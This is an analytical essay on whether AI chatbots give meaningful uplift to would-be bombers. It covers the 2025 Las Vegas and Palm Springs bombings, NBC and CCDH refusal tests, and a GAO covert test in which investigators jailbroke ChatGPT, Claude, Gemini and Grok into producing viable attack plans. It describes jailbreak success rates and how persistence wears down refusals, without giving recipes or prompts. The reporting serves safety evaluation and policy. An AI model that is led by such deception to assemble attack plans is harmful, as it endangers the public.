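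Since October, ChatGPT has withheld some details of past attacks from everyone, even when they are available elsewhere online, because OpenAI considers them dangerous. Yet under the March rules of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, a researcher who gets those details out of ChatGPT may earn nothing, because a search engine would also find them. The two policies have different purposes, and a company can sensibly withhold information without paying for every way around the restriction. Still, a jailbreak is harder to dismiss as trivial when it defeats a limit that OpenAI has just announced.

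Amadon's opening request, for a bomb like the one used in Oklahoma City, falls under the new limits. ChatGPT already refused that request in 2024, and its safeguards failed after he turned it into a game. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional talk of violence from talk that may be dangerous. This distinction helps a novelist who wants a bombing in the plot, but it helps much less with a working recipe inside a story, which is both fictional and dangerous. OpenAI has now said that the user's reason for asking makes no difference for questions about past attacks, and the same principle would suit bomb instructions.

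## Attacks and tests since 2025: do chatbots help bomb makers?

### How to measure uplift

To measure uplift, take the chance that someone who sets out to build a bomb succeeds when he has a chatbot as well as search engines, libraries and friends. Then subtract the chance that he succeeds with those other sources alone:

uplift = P(success with chatbot and other sources) − P(success with other sources alone)

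Nobody knows either number for bombs. The figures below are invented.

| Invented case | Success without chatbot | Success with chatbot | Uplift in success | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot repeats what a website offers | 5% | 5% | None | Six weeks either way |
| Chatbot saves time only | 5% | 5% | None | Six weeks falls to two days |
| Chatbot also corrects mistakes | 5% | 8% | 3 points | Six weeks falls to two days |

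In the first case, the chatbot's instructions may be viable, and an expert who read them would say so. They still provide no uplift, because a website would have served as well, and the 95 percent who fail do so for reasons that instructions can't fix, such as losing their nerve.

Time saved is a separate quantity that could matter a good deal, because a neighbour has more chances to notice something in six weeks of preparation than in two days. If fewer bombers were caught as a result, the success rate would rise too, so the second case assumes that no fewer are caught.

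Neither quantity includes people who would never have tried without a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a bombing and 50 succeed. If chatbots led another 500 to try, with the same 5 percent success rate, there would be 75 bombings instead of 50, with no uplift per attempt. A trial with a control group would not detect this increase, because the researchers assign the task to every participant.

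Such a trial would also need about 1,060 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 8 percent by the usual statistical standard. Researchers can't ask 2,000 people to build bombs, so they would have to grade written plans, which wouldn't test whether people could build the bombs.

### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion. Seven people suffered minor injuries and the hotel had little damage. A week later the police said that he had used ChatGPT in his preparations, asking about explosives, ammunition and whether certain purchases were legal in Arizona. These were plain questions, and the police described no jailbreak. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first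 case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts. This amounts to a claim of little or no uplift, which is plausible here because a Special Forces soldier is not a typical beginner. The limited damage is only weak evidence that ChatGPT's answers were unhelpful, because McMahill thought that the truck's body had directed much of the blast upward.

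The Palm Springs bombing did more harm. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in the Californian city, killing himself and injuring four other people. The evidence about AI comes from the federal complaint against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of supplying Bartkus with fertilizer. According to the complaint, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions. That doesn't establish that the answers were any good or that he followed them. Park died in custody that June, so no trial tested the allegations.

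The prominent cases since then have mostly involved weapons other than bombs. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions gunmen who used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, and users in Yemen who tried to build missiles using Anthropic's model. Anthropic says the attempt in Yemen failed.

### Tests of refusals

In October 2025 NBC News reported that a jailbreak had gotten several of OpenAI's models to give instructions for making explosives and other weapons. It worked 93 percent of the time on o4-mini, 49 percent on GPT-5-mini, and 97 percent on two models that anyone can download and run. Safeguards had improved on GPT-5, then the company's main model, which refused all 20 of NBC's requests, but weaker models remained in use.

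The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Their researchers posed as young people interested in violence. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the scenarios were based on real types of attack, including school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations, and bombings of synagogues and political parties. The prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist language. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses.

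ChatGPT helped in 61 percent of cases, according to the Turkish news site Harici, while Anthropic's Claude deflected or discouraged the user in 33 of 36 conversations. These figures combine all the kinds of attack, so they are not rates for bomb-making. Help could also mean something other than a recipe, such as one chatbot's list of nearby gun shops.

Meta, whose chatbot was among the ten, objected that simulated tests do not reflect how people really behave, according to the military news site SOFX. That is a fair reason not to treat the percentages as a forecast of ordinary use. It is a less convincing defence of the answers, since a chatbot that helps a pretend attacker would presumably help a real one who typed the same words.

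Chatbots may refuse questions about bombs more often than questions about other weapons. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* cites a Tech Against Terrorism report in which chatbots refused about 80 percent of queries about explosives, but about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms.

An 80 percent refusal rate offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of getting an answer, a person who made ten attempts would get at least one answer 89 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who gets an answer still has to build the bomb. But the effect of repeated attempts helps explain how Claude could do so well in CCDH's conversations and still comply with more persistent testers a few months later.

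### The government's covert test

Those testers worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, summarizes covert tests in spring 2026 of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used platforms.

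GAO chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran each platform once. It has not disclosed which platform produced which plan, so readers can't use the results to rank the companies, and nobody outside GAO and the companies can tell whether ChatGPT was one of the two that helped with a bomb.

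*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used undercover accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They would stop once a platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. They first tried prompts from published research, which failed on all four platforms. They then got past the safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common but has not disclosed.

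Each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. The two given the bomb scenario both proposed a vehicle bomb, one at a hotel and the other at a convention center. Both plans included ways to avoid police attention and exact dates and times, which ABC News reports were chosen to coincide with public events. The other two proposed attacks on specific substations, one with a drone and one with firearms.

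The investigators checked the plans much more thoroughly than TechCrunch could in 2024. They consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department, whose job covers the parts of a device that Taulbee's fertilizer research did not. According to Brinsa, they also visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and looked into whether buying those materials would trigger a report to the authorities. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work, said experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

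GAO did not build a bomb or verify every step. It used "viable" to mean that a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). One plan put roads in the wrong places, and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO found these mistakes by visiting the sites. An attacker might do the same, but this would use up some of the time he had saved and might get him noticed.

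Walsh acknowledged that the tests were not a statistically significant sample. Even if such a jailbreak attempt worked only half the time, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of four successes in four attempts, and a 1 in 4 chance of two in two on the bomb scenario. The results show that the safeguards could fail on every platform, but they don't give a failure rate.

### Refusals that did not prevent a plan

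The safeguards responded in every test by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. But one company locked GAO's account only after its chatbot had provided the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Parts of other conversations disappeared the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or a fault.

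One company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO and classed about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user toward something safer. FedScoop quotes Walsh as saying this was "almost showing off their safeguards". The company's breakdown includes no harmful answers, even though GAO had a plan at the end.

OpenAI's own count suggests how that could happen. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, less than 1 percent, fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. Those three may have contained nearly everything that mattered, or much of the plan may have come from answers that OpenAI still considers acceptable, each harmless enough by itself. The second possibility is more troubling because better refusals would not fix it. A company would have to judge where a whole conversation was heading.

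### The missing control group

According to Raw Story, the companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. They are right, and this seriously weakens one of GAO's claims. GAO concedes that the information was not new, but says that the platforms assembled it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The hours come from GAO's tests, but the weeks or months are an estimate, however well informed, because GAO had no second team working with a search engine and a library. Without that team, GAO can't measure the time saved or tell whether a would-be bomber's chance of success rose at all.

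GAO got the chatbots to give help that the companies had set them to refuse, and the experts thought the plans were viable. Both points hold even if all the information was available elsewhere.

GAO could have run a blind comparison by giving some investigators the same scenarios and the same 24 working hours but no chatbot. TechCrunch could have done something similar on a smaller scale in 2024. With so few plans, GAO's result would have been rough, but better than an estimate. The comparison would also have tested how much the investigators' own research skills mattered. They only pretended to be novices, and a professional investigator may be unusually good at getting information out of a chatbot or a library. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

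The companies' other replies are weaker. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company treats as lower risk, but a bomber could also buy a subscription. OpenAI and Google said the tests involved older models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since. This may well be true, and the results describe the chatbots of spring 2026, but nobody has repeated the tests to find out. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, though according to Mascaro it also acknowledged that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request.

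### Is the information already public?

Some people doubt that chatbots add much because bomb-making information is easy to find without them, as the Justice Department established in 1997. Researchers on extremism quoted in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* make the same point. One of them, Neves of the research organization Moonshot, asks whether an AI system provides anything a person could not otherwise obtain, and whether that makes a qualitative difference. OpenAI applies similar reasoning in its Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes jailbreaks that yield information a search engine would find.

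GAO's concession that its information was not new supports this view, and the Las Vegas case probably does too. But the public availability of information doesn't show that a chatbot gives no help. In 1996, a bad recipe that was publicly available nearly maimed a newsgroup member. A beginner has to find the material, tell good instructions from dangerously wrong ones and fit the pieces together, and may fail at any of these even with full internet access.

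### Is fast, tailored synthesis the help?

A rival view is that a chatbot contributes by putting the pieces together. GAO's plans support this view better than anything in the Amadon case, because each combined a method with a particular place, and three of the four also suggested timing. No manual does this for its reader. In a statement quoted by FedScoop, Hassan described the product as "a concrete playbook" that a terrorist could obtain in less than 12 hours.

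This very likely saves some time, but how much is unknown because there was no control group. Part of the saving is in choosing a target and a date, which many attackers have settled before they start. A faster plan is also not necessarily more successful. GAO's test makes the first case in the invented table look unlikely but does little to distinguish the second from the third.

### Are materials and skill the real obstacle?

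Someone with a good plan still has to obtain the materials and assemble them without attracting attention or blowing himself up. GAO's investigators had to stop before this stage, so their test can't show how many people would have got through it. The two bombings are consistent with the idea that this is the hard part. Livelsberger had military training, and Bartkus, according to prosecutors, had an accomplice who sent him fertilizer. Taulbee's research on fertilizer similarly assumed that it was better to intervene on the material than on the recipe.

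But completed bombings are a skewed sample. Anyone who set off a bomb must have had the materials and enough skill, and people who gave up for lack of either seldom appear in court papers. To learn what stops most would-be bombers, researchers would need to study failed attempts, especially by people who had a chatbot's help. The missile project in Yemen may be one such case, though it is not clear why it failed, and missiles are much harder to build than car bombs.

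The obstacle is also partly a lack of information. The platforms in GAO's grid tests listed specific equipment and explained how to buy it, and GAO judged that one platform in the bomb tests gave enough information to help someone escape detection and produce a very large device. Such advice could make materials easier to get. It is less clear that written advice can replace practice at assembling something dangerous, and none of these tests measured that.

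### Senator Hassan's proposals

GAO made no recommendations, but Hassan has some. She is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and has promised that one of her first hearings will be on AI risks. Her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, announces a push for AI safety legislation. Raw Story lists three aims:

- Block the release of models that lack adequate safeguards.
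- Require companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement.
- Create a continuing process for keeping protections up to date.

If "adequate" safeguards are ones that nobody can get past, all four platforms would have failed in spring 2026. Probably every other chatbot would have too, since Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic said in June that every safeguard the industry uses is vulnerable to jailbreaks. A workable law would need a less strict standard, such as how much time and skill a bypass takes, or how much help a user gets from the chatbot afterward. Measuring that help would require the comparison that GAO left out.

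Mandatory reporting would address a different failure, in which a company acts too late to withhold a plan, as the one that locked GAO's account did. A prompt report to the police could still be in time to stop an attack. OpenAI already makes such reports voluntarily. A legal duty would have to specify how much suspicion is enough, since novelists and chemistry students also ask about explosives, and a company facing penalties for not reporting would be tempted to report them all.

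The continuing process is possibly the most useful proposal, though the least dramatic. GAO ran its tests in the spring, completed its report in October and published it in November. By then, the companies could reply that their models had changed.
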